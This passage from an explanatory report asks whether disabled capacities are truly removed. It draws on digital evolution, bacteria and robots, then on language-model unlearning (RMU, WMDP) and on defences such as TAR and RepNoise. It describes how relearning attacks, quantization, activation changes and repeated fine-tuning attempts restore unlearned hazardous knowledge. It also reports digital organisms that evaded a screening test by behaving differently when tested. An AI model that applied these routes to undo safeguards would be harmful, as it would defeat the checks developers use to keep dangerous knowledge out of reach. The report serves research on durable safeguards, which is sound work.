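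OR may have been suppressed rather than removed. Avida counts a function only when a program outputs the answer, so a program could still compute OR on the way to EQU without outputting it. The experiment has no equivalent of a relearning test, because none of the environments restored the reward for a function after a population had lost it.

### Why AND was harder to remove

AND had the same relation to EQU on the knockout map as OR did, but only 47 of 100 populations lost AND when it was punished. To find out why, Ostrowski and colleagues traced the line of descent in those 47 populations to the step at which AND first disappeared. They could measure the effect of this step on fitness in 46 of them.

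All 46 steps were beneficial in the environment that penalized AND. When the researchers tested the same steps in an environment that rewarded EQU and ignored AND, 32 were harmful, 9 were neutral and 5 were beneficial. Without the penalty, selection would have eliminated most of the programs that took the first step away from AND.

The penalty helped, but the right mutations were rare. In 27 of the 46 cases, AND disappeared through a double mutation. Copying produced an average of 0.1 mutations per program, so the chance that a mutated program had at least two was

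1 − 0.1e^(−0.1) / (1 − e^(−0.1)) ≈ 4.9%

At that rate, only about 2 of the 46 steps should have been double mutations. The excess suggests that each change was often useless or harmful by itself. Of the 46 steps, 44 involved one or two of the same four positions in the program. The knockout map showed many ways to break AND, but very few of them left EQU and everything else the program needed intact.

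The need for simultaneous mutations, which can make a lost function hard to regain, here made an unwanted one hard to lose.

The size of the penalty may also have mattered. A program that performed EQU and AND equally often kept 3 of every 5 points it earned from EQU, while one that performed EQU and OR equally often kept only 2. Selection against OR was therefore stronger than against AND, so the difference between 100 losses and 47 may not be entirely due to how the programs encoded the two functions. A heavier penalty on AND might have removed it more often, though it would not have made the necessary double mutations more frequent.

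In three populations, the line of descent lost AND, regained it and then lost it again, all while the penalty was in force. A capacity can apparently return even when selection acts against it, perhaps because a mutation that restores it also does something useful.

### A penalty that improved the task

Populations performed EQU an average of 342.8 times when the environment punished AND, 31% more than the average of 261.2 when it did not.

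Ostrowski and colleagues checked whether these programs were really better by moving them to the environment without the penalty, where they were significantly fitter than the programs that had evolved there. The advantage took time to appear. In a pair of example populations, the one that evolved under the penalty was much less fit after 5,000 updates (Avida's unit of time) when tested without the penalty. By 100,000 updates it had overtaken the other, so an evaluator who stopped early would have reported a loss of fitness.

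The populations without the penalty probably got stuck at a design that most small changes made worse, although a better design existed that took more changes to reach. Penalizing AND lowered the fitness of the current design, so intermediate programs that would otherwise have lost out could spread, and some populations then reached the better design.

This was an average effect, and populations varied widely in both environments. It also came from one pair of functions and one ancestor. Punishing OR did not significantly improve EQU, so developers have no reason to expect that disabling a capacity will generally help the task.

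### Costly genes that survive beside useful ones

Overlap can also protect a function that selection would otherwise eliminate. *Genetic Architecture Promotes the Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation* (Frénoy, Taddei and Misevic, 2013) studied this in Aevol, a digital evolution platform with genetics closer to those of bacteria. Its organisms have double-stranded binary genomes, with signals that mark where genes start and stop being read.

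Some of these genes are metabolic and help the organism itself. Others make it secrete a public good, a molecule that spreads through the surroundings and can benefit any neighbour. Secretion uses resources, so an organism that stops secreting saves those resources while still benefiting from its neighbours' secretions. Biologists call such an organism a cheater.

A secretion gene and a metabolic gene may form an operon, in which they share start and stop signals. They may also overlap, so that the same stretch of genome codes for both, either on opposite strands or read from different starting points on the same strand. In both cases the genes are physically linked, so a mutation that stops secretion may also damage metabolism.

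The researchers first evolved fifty organisms that secreted large amounts, under conditions that rewarded secretion directly. They then founded several populations from each and made secretion costly. Secretion fell greatly in every case, but populations from some ancestors consistently stopped secreting altogether, while those from others kept secreting at a low level. The share of an ancestor's secretion genes that were linked to metabolic genes predicted how much secretion would remain, but the amount the ancestor had secreted did not. The secretion genes that survived were also much more likely to have such links than those present at the start.

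To test the proposed mechanism directly, Frénoy and colleagues then made many mutants from each ancestor and measured how often mutations reduced secretion without harming metabolism. Ancestors with fewer such mutations resisted cheaters better. This measure predicted resistance better than the physical links between genes did early in the experiment, but less well later on.

In another experiment, populations started without secretion and evolved it. Secretion genes had more links to metabolic genes than metabolic genes had to one another when secretion carried a large fitness penalty, but not when the penalty was small. A continuing penalty can therefore leave mainly the versions of a function that are hardest to separate from useful functions. If the same is true of other adaptive systems, weak and prolonged pressure against a dangerous capacity could make it harder to remove later.

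Engineers could also use this mechanism to protect a function by linking it to one that the system cannot do without. Frénoy and colleagues suggest doing this to prevent engineered organisms from losing genes, and a safeguard might be protected in the same way. However, *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* (dos Santos, Ghoul and West, 2018), a theoretical study, indicates that such a link stabilises cooperation only if further evolution cannot break it. Otherwise, selection can favour mutants that stop cooperating but keep the private benefit. The link broke in this way in the 47 Avida populations that dropped AND and kept EQU, so a safeguard that depends on entanglement may last only until a mutation breaks the link.

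### The return of a lost function

None of these experiments removed a function and then favoured its return. Yedid's 2007 dissertation, *Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms*, comes closer. Yedid evolved communities of Avida programs, some of which could live on the by-products of others, and then sharply reduced their resources for a time. Some communities lost the EQU function during this period. Yedid then restored the resources and observed whether EQU returned.

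Whether EQU evolved after the extinction depended partly on whether the community had evolved it before. But EQU also often appeared in lineages that had never had it, typically from ancestors low in the digital food web. These lineages are a natural version of the comparison system in a relearning test.

Yedid then started new populations from programs that had lived through the extinction. Some founders were the most abundant survivors of the lineage in which EQU had first evolved, although they no longer performed it. Others were the actual ancestors of the programs that later regained EQU. EQU was quite likely to evolve again even when the founder came from a community that had failed to regain it, and the ancestors did not always do better than the abundant survivors. Chance must have been part of why those communities failed to regain EQU. If a capacity does not return in a single recovery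 test, that is therefore weak evidence that it is gone for good.

Populations that regained EQU often reused many of the old instructions, but the extent varied widely. Some had apparently kept much of the original mechanism, while others had to rebuild most of it.

### Bacteria that regained the ability to swim

A living population is a useful check on these results because nobody designed how its genes interact. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* is a soil bacterium that swims with flagella, which are thin, rotating tails. The protein FleQ is the master switch for the genes that build them. In *Evolutionary rewiring of bacterial regulatory networks*, Taylor, Mulley and colleagues (2015) deleted the gene for FleQ. They also disabled a gene needed to make a slippery substance that would have let the bacteria slide instead of swim.

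The bacteria could no longer move, although they still had all the genes for building flagella. The researchers placed them on soft agar, where they would use up the nearby food and starve unless they moved. This put very strong pressure on them to regain movement.

Movement returned in as little as 96 hours, according to Taylor and Rice (2026), in *Transcription Factor Promiscuity Drives Regulatory Rewiring and Evolvability in Gene Networks*, a review of about a decade of this research. The bacteria had recruited NtrC, a protein that normally switches on genes for taking up nitrogen. It happened in two steps:

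1. A mutation in one of three nitrogen genes greatly increased the amount of active NtrC. With so much of it in the cell, some began to switch on the flagellum genes, and the bacteria swam slowly.
2. A mutation in the gene for NtrC itself shifted its activity away from the nitrogen genes and towards the flagellum genes. The bacteria swam faster, and the activity of the flagellum genes returned to its original level.

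The same two steps occurred in two independent strains. Deleting FleQ had only suppressed the capacity to swim.

Recovery had harmful side effects. High levels of nitrogen are toxic to bacteria with one of the first-step mutations, and the second step reduced the activity of the nitrogen genes. The bacteria also could no longer regulate their flagella normally in response to the environment. These effects mattered less on the agar, where the cells were starving.

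It is uncertain how far the side effects spread through the cell. NtrC and FleQ belong to a family of 22 related regulators. Taylor and colleagues reported that, among the genes that depend on the family's partner protein, only those for nitrogen and flagella became more active. But *Evolutionary innovation through transcription factor rewiring in microbes is shaped by levels* (Shepherd, Pierce and Taylor, 2023) reports increases in 70% of the genes the family controls, based on the earlier gene-activity data.

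### Closing one route after another

Shepherd and colleagues next deleted NtrC as well as FleQ, and then a third regulator. They gave the bacteria six weeks to regain movement.

| Deleted regulators | Lines that moved again | Average time until movement returned |
|---|---|---|
| FleQ | 22 of 22 | 4.2 days |
| FleQ and NtrC | 15 of 160 | 18.7 days |
| FleQ, NtrC and PFLU1132 | 0 of 192 | No recovery |

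The 15 lines that recovered without NtrC used PFLU1132, another member of the family. All had a mutation in the gene for the protein thought to control PFLU1132, and in 13 it was the only mutation found. When the researchers put the most common of these mutations into bacteria that still had NtrC, they swam too. So the second route had been available from the start, but the route through NtrC had always been faster. A recovery test that stops at the first successful workaround can miss others.

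Deleting NtrC made recovery rarer and less complete. In a swimming race, bacteria with the most common PFLU1132-route mutation went 31% as far as comparable bacteria that used NtrC. However, they grew better in nutrient broth, so recovering by this route had a smaller side effect. The race did not compare either kind of recovered bacteria with the original strain, so it does not show what fraction of the original swimming ability either kind recovered.

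After the third deletion, none of the 192 lines moved again. This is the strongest success in the series, but a much larger experiment might still find rare recoveries. Even if 1.5% of lines could recover within six weeks, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 192.

Later work also found more potential routes to restored movement. Taylor and Rice report that when experimenters artificially raised the amounts of other regulators in the family, six more could restore movement with new mutations. Under the original conditions, these regulators were probably too scarce or inactive for a few mutations to recruit them. The three deletions had closed the routes the bacteria could easily reach, but a change in conditions could open others.

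Researchers could not have identified these routes just by looking for proteins that resemble FleQ. Taylor and Rice compared the sequences and predicted structures of the whole proteins and of their DNA-binding parts. Neither NtrC nor PFLU1132 stood out as especially similar to FleQ on any of these measures.

How easily mutations can make a regulator abundant and active seems to matter more, provided that it already has a weak tendency to act on the flagellum genes. NtrC can increase its own production, so one mutation makes it both more active and more abundant, whereas PFLU1132 needed a separate mutation for each change. Taylor and colleagues had earlier suggested that NtrC also has an advantage because starvation already activates the nitrogen system. Predicting how a disabled capacity will return would therefore require knowing what else in the system is active, as well as which parts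 look like the missing one.

Shepherd and colleagues caution that their findings mainly concern cases in which a related regulator replaces the missing one. The bacteria could also recover so quickly because their flagellum genes were intact. Recovery would probably have been much harder if those genes had been deleted.

### How trained networks differ

The frequencies in these experiments do not carry over to neural networks, because mutation and training produce change in different ways. An Avida population can get stuck when two instructions have to change at once. Training usually changes many weights together, so it may not get stuck in the same way. This could make a dangerous capacity easier to separate from the task, but also easier to restore later.

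Avida can also check every output for AND or OR, and a program loses processor time whenever it performs a punished function. No monitor this complete exists for an ability like deception or writing malicious code, so developers can penalise only the examples they recognise. OR disappeared from all 200 populations when it was punished, but the penalty never missed a case, which is a much easier condition than developers of language models face.

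An Avida knockout disables a single instruction, and the experimenter can then test the function exactly. The boundaries between functions are probably less sharp in a network, so it is much harder to establish whether a dangerous ability is part of a useful one, as AND was part of EQU.

The bacterial experiments are also limited as a model of unlearning. The researchers knew that the flagellum genes were intact because they had deleted only the regulators, but developers who use unlearning on a network usually don't know whether the mechanism behind the ability is intact.

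## Reported cases from evolving programs and robots

The Avida and bacterial experiments were designed to measure how functions disappear and return. Other evidence from evolving systems comes from researchers who disabled something for a different purpose, or by accident, and got unexpected results. Lehman and colleagues collected many of these accounts from the people involved, and some of the original papers contain measurements that the short accounts leave out.

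### Screening out faster replication

Charles Ofria, who also worked on the Avida experiments with AND and OR, wanted to know how digital organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates. His organisms could also gain speed by performing tasks, so he tried to stop them from evolving faster replication in order to study robustness separately. Selection worked against this because it favored organisms that copied themselves faster.

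His system paused whenever a mutation occurred, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first but later began to rise.

Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated faster in the main population. A screen that also deleted very slow mutants would have caught them, but would have removed many of the harmful mutations that Ofria wanted to study.

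He then randomised the test inputs to match those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs a task half the time and so has a 50% chance of passing the test.

Suppose 1,000 mutants behave this way, and performing the task gives an organism 50% more offspring. The system deletes the 500 or so that perform it during the test. The other 500 enter the population, where they perform it half the time and leave 25% more offspring on average. The system tests only new mutants, so it doesn't test their exact copies. If other organisms only replace themselves, the 500 survivors will have about 1,220 descendants after four generations, which is more than the original 1,000 mutants.

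Testing each mutant several times would have made the screen stricter, but mutants that performed the task only occasionally might still have passed. A mutant that performs the task half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten independent tests, while one that performs it a tenth of the time has a 35% chance. Repeated tests would therefore limit how much a mutant could gain, but small gains could still accumulate.

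Ofria finally succeeded with a system that tracked replication rates along each lineage in the live population and eliminated any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Because the system measured organisms where they competed, they could no longer evade it by behaving differently in a test. The organisms could presumably still produce faster mutants, so the capacity stayed suppressed only while the system ran.

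### Robots that lost the use of a part

Ecarlat and colleagues also disabled the gripper deliberately. Before they did, the robot arm had built up a range of movements, including throwing the box into a basket. To force the fingers open, the arm pushed the box towards its base, brought the closed gripper in behind the box and swept quickly across the table.

The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, makes this kind of recovery easier to find. It groups results by where the box ends up and keeps the best solution found for each place. It therefore keeps an odd movement even if that movement is the best way to reach only one place, and can then make variations on it. Preventing this recovery would have required a lock that held the fingers shut against an impact.

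Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm, OSCAR-6, to a target in midair, but a bug in a new version of their simulator had completely disabled the arm's main motor. The arm could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. The evolved networks made it swing its elbow slowly away from the target and then whip it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot, and repeat this until it reached the target.

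Evolution took five times as long as before, which is how the researchers noticed the problem. Disabling the motor had delayed success but had not prevented it. If they had stopped the search after twice the usual time, they might have concluded that the arm could not reach distant targets without its motor.

In a system that evolved swimming creatures, another accidental restriction prevented mutations from deleting a body part. One creature had acquired a large block early in its evolution, and the block later interfered with swimming. Selection for speed favoured mutations that shrank the block to the smallest permitted size and moved it to where it did the least harm. These changes gave the creature most of the benefit of losing the block.

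### Walking without feet, and with missing legs

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar surprise with a six-legged robot, although nobody had disabled its feet. The researchers used MAP-Elites to search for the fastest simulated gait for each combination of ground-contact times across the six feet. Each foot had five possible values, from 0% to 100% of the time, which gave 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The search found gaits for about 13,000 of them.

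One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground, and the team thought it was impossible to fill. According to Lehman and colleagues, the search produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Forbidding foot contact did not prevent walking, because the search still rewarded speed and the foot measurements ignored the elbows.

Cully and colleagues also damaged a physical version of the robot to see whether it could recover. The robot started with the map of gaits from the simulation, tried a promising one, measured the speed and updated its predictions for similar gaits. It normally stopped searching once it found a gait at least 90% as fast as the best speed it still predicted. The table gives median speeds from 40 runs for each kind of damage. Before any damage, the same method had reached 0.32 metres per second.

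| Damage | Speed with a standard hand-designed gait (m/s) | Speed after adaptation (m/s) | Approximate recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 71% |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 66% |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 44% |

These recovery fractions use 0.32 as the original speed and the hand-designed gait to measure performance after damage. They are approximate because the damage might have slowed the robot's own best gait more or less than it slowed the hand-designed one.

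The robot typically needed about a minute and eight trials to adapt. This speed depended on maps that the researchers had built beforehand, simulating 40 million gaits for each one. In simulated tests, a standard search that adjusted the robot's 36 movement settings without a map failed to find working gaits. A system that has already explored many ways of doing a task may therefore recover much faster than one that starts searching only after the damage.

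The designers of a robot on a rescue mission want it to recover this way, but the same variety of methods would be a problem if they were trying to disable its ability to walk.

### Dependence on parts that seemed irrelevant

Disabling parts of Adrian Thompson's tone-detecting circuit made it worse at detecting tones. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search for parts that could be disabled safely. The circuit occupied 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit. If performance fell, the program restored the cell. Otherwise it left the cell disabled and tried another.

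This removed most of the circuit without affecting its behaviour, leaving only 32 cells in use. Some of those had no connected path to the output. Disabling most of these had small effects, such as occasional unwanted pulses, but disabling one of them severely damaged performance. Thompson was not certain that electromagnetic coupling was the cause, and suggested the power-supply wiring as another possibility.

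During the search, disabling certain cells reduced performance too little for the automatic test to detect, so the program left them disabled. Once it had disabled all of them, the combined loss was quite noticeable. Thompson had to step in and watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch rare errors. Developers who disable many parts of a trained network could also miss a combined loss in performance if they check each change separately against a tolerance and never compare the final system with the original.

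Thompson did not let the circuit evolve again after disabling its cells, so that experiment did not test recovery. He did test recovery from a different disruption, moving the evolved population of circuits to another area of the chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population was already within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations of selection for telling the tones apart, performance was perfect again. The original population had needed about 4,100 generations to eliminate its last visible errors. A population can thus already contain a member that can replace a function its best member has lost.

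### Programs that borrowed the ability to copy

Tierra, a digital world built by the biologist Thomas Ray, shows how a program can lose its own code for a capacity and still use that capacity by running another program's code. Its organisms are short programs that share a computer's memory and compete for processor time. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) explains that each program could write only to its own blocks of memory but could read and run the others' code.

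Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions. Short patterns in its code marked important places, such as the start of the copying procedure and the end of the program. The first parasite could arise from one mutation, in these steps:

1. The mutation changed the pattern that marked the copying procedure into the one that marked the program's end.
2. The mutant therefore calculated its length as 45 instructions and gave its offspring only those, without the copying procedure.
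3. When the offspring tried to copy itself, Tierra searched the nearby memory for the missing pattern.
4. If a neighbour had a copying procedure within range, the offspring ran it and produced a copy of itself.

Mutation accidentally disabled self-copying in some programs, and competition to reproduce rewarded those that worked around the loss. These parasites could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much code to copy (Ray 1996, *Parasites*).

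A parasite could replicate only when hosts were present, so an evaluator who tested it alone would have wrongly concluded that the capacity was gone. Ray also divided the original program by hand into two overlapping programs, which could replicate only when they were together.

When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a copying procedure to use one. Their failed attempts counted as errors, which moved them up the queue for deletion, and the host population then recovered. Some programs of 79 instructions also evolved resistance. Parasites repeatedly appeared in populations dominated by programs of this size but failed to spread, sometimes for long periods. Resistance did block parasitism in these cases, although some later parasites evolved ways around it. Other programs drove parasites to extinction by taking over their processor time.

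Ray tried to disable evolution in some experiments so that he could study how the existing programs interacted. Ray (1995), in *Ecology*, reports that setting the mutation rate to zero was not enough when parasites were present. The parasites copied inaccurately and scrambled other programs' code, which produced new variants without any mutations. Ray had to add a rule that every program must produce offspring identical to itself.

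### Deliberate restrictions and accidents

Ofria's screen, the disabled gripper and Ray's mutation setting most resemble safety restrictions, because in each case someone deliberately tried to stop a system from doing something. The researchers did this to get a cleaner experiment or to see what the system would do, not for safety. The first attempt failed in all three cases, but Ofria and Ray eventually found rules that worked.

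Tierra's write protection was also deliberate. It stopped programs from overwriting their neighbours, but it was never meant to stop them from running their neighbours' code, so the parasites could do this without breaching it.

The dead motor in OSCAR-6, the undeletable body parts and the first parasite's missing copying procedure were accidents. They show that a system can work around a loss, but they provide little evidence of how well a careful designer could prevent such workarounds. Cully and colleagues damaged their robot deliberately, but they had also equipped it to recover. Thompson disabled cells to understand his circuit, and elbow walking arose from a category in a search, so neither case tested a restriction on a dangerous capacity.

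Lehman and colleagues also describe developers who noticed an unwanted behaviour and changed the task or the simulator to stop it, sometimes successfully.

| What the developers rewarded | Unwanted behaviour | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed over simulated ground | Tall creatures gained speed by falling over | Let creatures settle before scoring began | Falling no longer paid |
| Jumping high | Some creatures were motionless towers | Scored the height of the block that started lowest | Creatures with long poles somersaulted without jumping |
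| Learning which items were poisonous | Networks followed the alternating order of food and poison | Randomised the order | The shortcut stopped working |
| Getting past walls in a video game | Robots used a bug to walk up the walls | Fixed the bug | Robots walked around the walls |
| Finding low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | All the atoms occupied the same point | Ruled this out in the physics model | New solutions broke another physical law |

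In the successful changes, the developers removed a particular opportunity that they could identify exactly, without having to remove a general ability from the system.

### What surprising stories leave out

We can't estimate a success rate from the three successes in these five examples, or from the failures among the deliberate restrictions. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. This process favored surprising results, and a researcher whose disabled gripper stayed disabled would have had none to submit.

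Suppose researchers in two fields each make 1,000 attempts to disable something, and 10 attempts fail in a surprising way in the first field and 300 in the second. An editor who prints the five best stories from each field could produce two equally striking collections, even though surprising failures are 30 times as common in the second field.

Lehman and colleagues say that the variety of their stories shows how common surprising results are. The stories show that such results occur in many kinds of system, but estimating how common they are would require knowing how many experiments went as expected. Lehman and colleagues propose a survey of how often researchers are surprised. A better study of restrictions would register each attempt before testing it, put every system under the same pressure and count all the outcomes.

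Cully and colleagues ran a fixed number of experiments for each kind of damage to their robot, and only 2 of the 240 main experiments reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule. This is useful evidence about a robot with a prepared map of gaits, but we can't infer from it how often disabling a capacity works in systems without such a map.

Some failures may also go unreported, because a workaround enters a collection like this only if someone notices it. Ofria noticed his because he was measuring the rate he had tried to hold constant. Lehman and colleagues add that scientific papers usually present the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones. A paper that reports a working restriction may therefore leave out several earlier versions that the system got around.

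## Relearning experiments on language models after unlearning

Language models allow a more systematic test than evolving robots do, because researchers can make exact copies of a model after unlearning and give every copy the same further training. Most of these experiments score the model on multiple-choice questions about a dangerous subject, so they measure its knowledge better than they measure what it could help someone do.

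### Gradient ascent and representation misdirection

Gradient ascent, one of the simplest unlearning methods, reverses ordinary training on the forget domain:

θ_new = θ + η∇L_forget(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, ∇L_forget points in the direction that increases error on the forget domain fastest, and η sets the step size. Nothing in the formula protects other abilities, and the error has no upper limit, so too many steps can ruin the model's general language ability. Gradient difference adds the retain term for this reason.

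Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the inside of the model instead of its outputs. Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which the next layer uses. RMU trains the model to produce useless representations when the text concerns the forget domain. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, write its loss in a form equivalent to

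L = E_forget‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α E_retain‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where h(x) is the representation of a token in the model being trained, h₀(x) is its representation in the original model, and E is an average over the tokens of each domain. The vector u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, c sets how far along it the target lies, and α sets the weight of the retain term.

Suppose each representation has only two numbers. If a forget-domain token has the representation (1, 2) and the target c·u is (6, 8), the squared distance is 25 + 36 = 61, and training reduces it by moving the representation towards the target. If the representation of a retain-domain token drifts from (3, 1) to (3, 2), the squared distance is only 1, but with α = 100 it adds 100 to the loss. The model therefore learns to scramble its representations of forget-domain text while leaving those of retain-domain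 text alone.

RMU changes only some of the lower layers. Anything stored in the other layers can survive without receiving the signals that would normally activate it. That alone is a reason to suspect that RMU suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, but *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still describes RMU as one of the most widely used unlearning methods.

### The original claim

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. To avoid publishing instructions for causing harm, the experts who wrote it asked about precursors and components of the most dangerous knowledge. They also withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive. The tested models scored about the same on the withheld questions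 as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable proxy.

The paper's first version had 4,157 questions and called its method CUT. CUT had the same two-part structure as RMU, but it chose its direction by comparing the model's representations of prompts that addressed it as a novice and as an expert. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions and uses RMU. The first version reported these scores for CUT, where 25% on WMDP is what guessing would achieve:

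| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

These results come from models that are now far behind the best, but they were a real advance at the time. On Zephyr-7B, the one of three earlier methods that lowered biosecurity accuracy the most still left it at 45.2% and reduced MMLU accuracy by 4.8 points.

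Li and colleagues also had evidence that the knowledge was gone. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answers from the model's internal representations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps. But that search used one question from each of two subjects, and neither test involved training the model further.

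### What the retain scores left out

The MMLU average dropped only slightly, but losses were larger close to the forget domain. Zephyr-7B kept its scores in college biology and college computer science, but its scores in virology and computer security fell sharply, which is a large loss of performance for a virologist or a security engineer.

The loss in general performance also varies between experiments. In *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a close variant of RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6% and its MMLU score only from 58.4% to 55.9%. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's biosecurity score from 64.0% to 26.7%, but its MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 45.5%. Developers therefore have to show, for each model and each setting of the method, that the loss is small.

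Dang and colleagues also found changes that an ordinary retain test would miss. When they replaced the random direction with one associated with positive sentiment, the unlearned Zephyr-7B correctly labelled only 43.9% of negative review sentences, down from 82.5%, although its MMLU score was still 54.8%. With a random direction, it labelled 77.1% correctly. The damage can also be hard to predict from the subject matter. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find that removing one person or brand can degrade a model's knowledge of others that seem unrelated.

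### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger's design is the clearest test of whether RMU deletes knowledge, because the retraining facts give no help in guessing the test facts. They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. The real knowledge came from the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects that have little in common, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions.

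The researchers divided the facts into five parts of 157 questions each and trained the model to unlearn all five. Then they retrained it on four parts and tested it on the fifth. Unlearning used ordinary prose and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass just by disrupting one format.

For all three methods and all three kinds of real knowledge, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Retraining on four parts of the facts could not have taught the model the fifth, so most of that knowledge must have remained in the weights. Deeb and Roger put the sampling uncertainty at no more than about 5.5 percentage points. They also retrained the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had themselves treated with RMU and recovered most of its lost accuracy, so a faulty reimplementation of RMU can't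 explain the result.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the retain term had stopped the methods from removing enough knowledge. On the event dates, they strengthened RMU until retain accuracy fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates. Functional entanglement was not the main obstacle here, since RMU failed to delete the knowledge even when it was allowed to damage the rest of the model.

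The results differed for the invented birth years, which the model had learned by fine-tuning rather than in pre-training. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, it regained less than 35% of the comparison accuracy, though the share was still high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, experiments that teach a model new facts and then remove them will tend to overstate how well an unlearning method works on dangerous knowledge in real models, which mostly comes from pre-training.

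Their test can also miss knowledge. If a separate mechanism hid each fact, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. To see how serious this problem was, they built a model meant to hide birth years individually. They froze the later half of its layers and taught it the years until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze the earlier half, where the facts were, and unlearned some of the years while keeping others. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, a recovery fraction of 76%. The test detected the hidden facts in this artificial case, but it might not detect them in every natural one.

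### Recovery without further training

Some of the suppressed knowledge comes back without retraining. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that a simple change to an RMU model's internal signals while it runs made the model mostly coherent again on hazardous subjects and restored a significant part of its knowledge, though not all. The post concludes that RMU both floods the model's internal signals with junk, which is easy to clear, and makes some knowledge inaccessible at a deeper level.

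Łucki and colleagues' description of RMU fits this. They found that the method is highly sensitive to keywords and acts almost like a switch. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the model distorts its representations of all later tokens. This would also explain why linear probes found so little, since a probe reads the signals passing through the model, and the weights can still contain knowledge that those signals never reach. Activation stitching, which feeds one model's internal signals into another, is a more direct way to look for that knowledge.

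Compression can also undo unlearning. Developers often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, studied unlearning methods that also try to preserve general performance. At full precision, the unlearned models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After 4-bit quantization, with no further training, they retained 83%, a recovery fraction of about 78%.

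The likely reason is that these methods change each weight very little, to avoid harming other tasks. Suppose quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 and the change is lost. If it moves the weight to 0.58, the rounded value is 0.6 and the change remains. Keeping the changes small therefore protects the retain domain but makes the unlearning easy to undo by accident. Quantization did not restore the forgotten material in the Yi-6B experiment described earlier, so the effect is not universal. A developer who releases an unlearned model should still test the compressed versions that people will run.

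### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can try to make unlearning harder to reverse. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, a method that simulates relearning attacks during training. It repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on the dangerous material, measures how much of the capability the copy has recovered, and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will recover less. A retain term in the training objective protects ordinary performance. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, far more than conventional unlearning had.

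This approach is weak because the developers choose which attacks to rehearse. Deeb and Roger point out that the TAR paper found the method vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added or selected weights. They also tested a related defence, RepNoise by Rosati and colleagues, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material so that fine-tuning has less to build on. After an extensive search over training settings, the protected model did as well on the held-out facts as the original model did after fine-tuning.

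Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that the defences could fail after small changes to the evaluation, in some cases only a different random ordering of the training examples. They argued that the original tests were too narrow to support the claims, though they didn't conclude that durable safeguards are impossible. They urged developers to state exactly which attacks a defence withstands.

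The sensitivity to random choices matters because anyone with a copy of the weights can keep trying. If a single attempt has a 30% chance of success, three attempts will all fail about 34% of the time, but ten will all fail less than 3% of the time. A developer who stops after three failures may therefore report a robust defence. For an open-weight model, the best result from many attempts is more informative than the average result.

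### How quickly knowledge returned in a 2026 experiment

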